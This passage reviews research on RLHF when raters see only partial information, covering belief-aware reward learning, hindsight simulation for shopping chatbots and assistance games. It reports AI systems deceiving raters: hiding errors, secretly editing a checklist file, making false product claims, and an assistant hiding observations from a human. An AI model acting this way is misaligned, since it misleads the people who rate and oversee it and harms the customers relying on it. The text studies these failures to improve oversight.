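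*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes other experiments that produced similar behaviour, though they did not test the theorem's assumptions. In 2017, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera but looked as if it was holding the ball, so the raters rewarded the wrong behaviour. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that a language model altered a file out of a simulated rater's sight, making an unfinished checklist look complete. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that trained models could mislead people who had too little time or skill to check answers and computer programs. Those people may have had all the evidence, so they could have formed false beliefs even with a complete log.

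### When knowing the belief is enough

If the learner knows what the rater believes, it can sometimes infer the true reward. In Lang and colleagues' other main example, an AI installs Python for a reward of 1 and can then try to install NumPy, a mathematics package, for 5 more. A failed attempt at NumPy subtracts 1 and appears in the log. A successful one leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the AI had skipped NumPy. The AI can ask for a detailed log, but this subtracts 1 because the rater dislikes reading it.

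A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success gives the silent log a score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. Ordinary RLHF then teaches the AI to skip NumPy. If the rater is only 10% sure, the silent log scores 1.5, and if the success rate is 50%, the AI learns to produce the detailed log even though the rater would prefer not to read it.

A learner given the rater's 90% belief can avoid both mistakes. In other logs, a failed NumPy attempt without Python scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0, so a failure lowers the score by 1. Python followed by a failure scores 0, so Python alone must be worth 1. The learner can then solve 5.5 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x to get x = 6, the value of a quiet success.

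The same approach doesn't work for CUDA, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer from the ratings only that their values average 11. Each is actually worth 11, but the ratings would be the same if success were worth 1 without suppression and 21 with it. If the learner settled on those values, the AI would be trained to hide its errors.

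Two total rewards G and G + G′ produce identical ratings if G′ averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such G′ the ambiguity, counting only those that a reward on individual states could produce. If this set contains only zero, the ratings determine the true total reward up to a constant, and a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Otherwise, the learner may pick a reward that leads to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

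Lang and colleagues compared the two approaches in four settings with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the rater's belief found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting also fitted other rewards.

### Describing beliefs by features

No real rater has a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs by features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The true reward and the rater's score use the same values but different amounts of each feature:

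true reward = Σ (actual amount of the feature) × (its value to the rater)

rater's score = Σ (amount the rater believes is there) × (its value to the rater)

Suppose a rater gives the robot hand 8 points because they believe it grasped the ball, when it did not. A learner with access to this belief can infer that grasping is worth 8 points and that this attempt is worth 0. As with the walker and the food trucks, the learner needs the belief to interpret the choice, but here it takes the belief as given.

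Some ambiguity remains if the rater believes in every video that the robot both grasped and lifted the ball. The scores then reflect only the combined value of the two, so the learner can't value a grasp without a lift. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs about different observations span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can really occur.

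Nobody has a list of the features a rater uses. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the rater's true model if it can represent every reward and every pattern of scores that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, assuming that a linear translation connects these features to human concepts. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave testing the idea to future work.

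### Giving the reward model only what the rater saw

Another possible fix is to train the reward model on the same log the rater read, leaving out the AI's hidden actions. This could help when data is limited. For example, if hidden temporary files happened to coincide with good ratings, a reward model trained on data that included the files might learn to reward them.

With unlimited data, however, the restriction makes no difference in Lang and colleagues' setting. G_obs already depends only on the log, so the AI in the CUDA example would still learn to hide its errors.

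They also prove that changing how the rater scores each log can't always fix this. In their example, retold here with an invented story, an AI can skip a repair, do a sloppy one or do a thorough one. The thorough repair is best, but it occasionally runs out of time and leaves the same log as skipping. Otherwise, it leaves the same log as a sloppy repair. If a finished repair scores higher than a skipped one, the AI prefers the sloppy repair because it always finishes. If a skipped repair scores higher, the AI skips. No way of scoring the two logs makes the thorough repair the AI's first choice, so the rater needs to see something else.

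### Judging after the consequences

A rater can often learn more by waiting. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise customers. A customer who rates the conversation immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses another model to simulate what the customer does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulation before judging the conversation. The simulation must not depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so that exaggerating can't improve the simulated outcome.

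They prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to look. If later rewards count less by a factor γ per step, and the rater sees N steps of consequences, the steps they don't see can change the comparison between two attempts by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only consequences that come too late for the rater to see, so it doesn't limit the harm from errors in simulating earlier consequences.

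In the main experiment, customers chose among three products with features that only the chatbot could see. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, on 10,000 comparisons. A larger language model played both the customers and the raters, so the training used no human feedback.

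With immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' true score was −0.71. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but the true score rose to 0.18. When the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, less accurately, the true score was still 0.12.

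Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about the products and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
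| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell from the conversation which chatbot served them better, but the outcomes made it clear. This is good evidence that hindsight training helps human customers, though it doesn't test how well human raters would train a chatbot. The shop setting also suits the method, because customers soon learn from the purchase whether the chatbot told the truth.

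A rater can't always tell what the AI did by checking the result. A rater who tried to use NumPy would discover whether the AI had installed it, and so what the silent log meant. But a rater who tried to use CUDA would find it missing both when the AI had stopped after installing the driver and when it had hidden a failure. The rater would still have to guess which had happened, so the AI would still have a reason to hide its errors.

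### What raters think the AI can do

A rater can see everything in two videos and still not know how the AI will handle similar situations later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who wrongly expects perfect driving will teach an imperfect AI to drive along the cliff.

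Their model replaces the reward in the softmax rule with how good each action would be if the AI went on to drive as the rater expects. They compare the rater's beliefs with the ideal ones, meaning those that would lead to the best policy that ratings of these examples could produce. If the rater misjudges the value of any action by at most δ, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

compared with that best policy. The proof assumes comparisons of single actions, error-free choices and a policy that stores a separate action for each state. Large neural networks don't work this way, because training on one situation also changes how they behave in others.

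Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world with cliffs, varying how often the AI acted at random and how often simulated raters expected it to. When half of the AI's actions were random, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who expected no random actions. But when 10% of actions were random, raters who expected none did better than raters who correctly expected 10%, with average returns of 3.11 and 1.47 respectively.

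They also tested whether human ratings depend on such beliefs. Participants compared 15 pairs of driving videos, each pair showing one faster car and one more cautious car. Beforehand, some had watched a car drive well, some had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and others had watched neither. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The study shows that beliefs affect ratings, but it doesn't show how much this harms an AI, because the researchers didn't train a car on the ratings.

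Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of the AI's current behaviour during training. This might also help with the CUDA problem. If the examples revealed how often the AI hides errors, raters could adjust their suspicion as the policy changed.

### When the learner has to estimate the state

So far the learner has known what happened, even when the rater didn't. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that can't see the state either. The learner estimates the state from its observations, using a world model that it also has to learn. Zolnouri and Cayci split the error in the inferred reward into three parts. One comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as the learner collects more. Another comes from the inaccurate world model and doesn't shrink with more comparisons.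 The third is a bias from regularisation, which keeps the calculation stable when the examples are too similar.

Errors in the state estimate could build up, because each new estimate starts from the last. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that on average the error after t steps is at most

c × (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P) × (4 − 3κ_Φ)

as long as α is below 1. Here c measures the inaccuracy of the world model. κ_P is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one and 0 if some pair of states can never lead to the same next state. κ_Φ is the corresponding measure for observations, and is 1 if they carry no information about the state. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, so the error never exceeds 2c however long the task lasts.

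The guarantee therefore suits hidden facts that soon stop mattering. If a hidden fact, such as whether an installation failed, never changes, κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. The error might still stay small, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The analysis also assumes that raters use the correct probabilities given the observations, so it doesn't cover raters whom the AI has misled.

### An assistant that shares the goal

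In RLHF, the AI hides errors because it is trained to get high ratings. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons et al., 2024) shows that an AI can have reason to hide things even when it shares the person's goal. An assistance game has two players, a human and an AI assistant, who both try to maximise the human's reward, although only the human knows what that reward is. In the partially observable version, each player may also see things that the other doesn't. The paper proves that the assistant can have three kinds of reason to interfere with what the human observes. The examples below are made up.

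The assistant may have private information to pass on. Suppose a user picks one of two programs by reading their descriptions, and only the assistant has the information that one of them won't run on the user's computer. If it has no way to say so, it could hide that program's description. A user who understands this signal will pick the program that runs, but will lose a description they might have wanted to read.

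The assistant may also hide information to learn the user's tastes. Suppose half of users generally value speed and half value ease of use, but a test result would lead all of them to choose the fast program for today's job. If the assistant hides the result, each user picks the kind of program they generally like. Those who value ease lose 2 points today, an average loss of 1 point across all users. But if knowing a user's taste prevents a 1-point mistake in half of the next ten jobs, the assistant gains 5 points. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for hiding information applies when people choose what is best for them at the moment. It disappears if people choose optimally, taking into account what the assistant will learn, or if they can tell the assistant their preferences.

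The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose program A is always better than program B, by 7 points on half of all days and by 1 point on the rest. If a user who follows the softmax rule with β = 1 knows which kind of day it is, they pick B on 27% of the 1-point days and hardly ever on the 7-point days, for an average loss of about 0.14 points. If the assistant hides which kind of day it is, the user expects a difference of 4 points every day and picks B only 1.8% of the time, for an average loss of about 0.07 points.

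Hiding something from a person therefore does not prove that an AI has a different goal. These results are about ideal players, however, and hiding information has a drawback even when it helps. In an experimental model, Emmons and colleagues found that interference let the assistant communicate what it knew but destroyed information the human could have used. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to interfere. Letting the two sides talk directly would remove some of these incentives and make any remaining interference easier to question.
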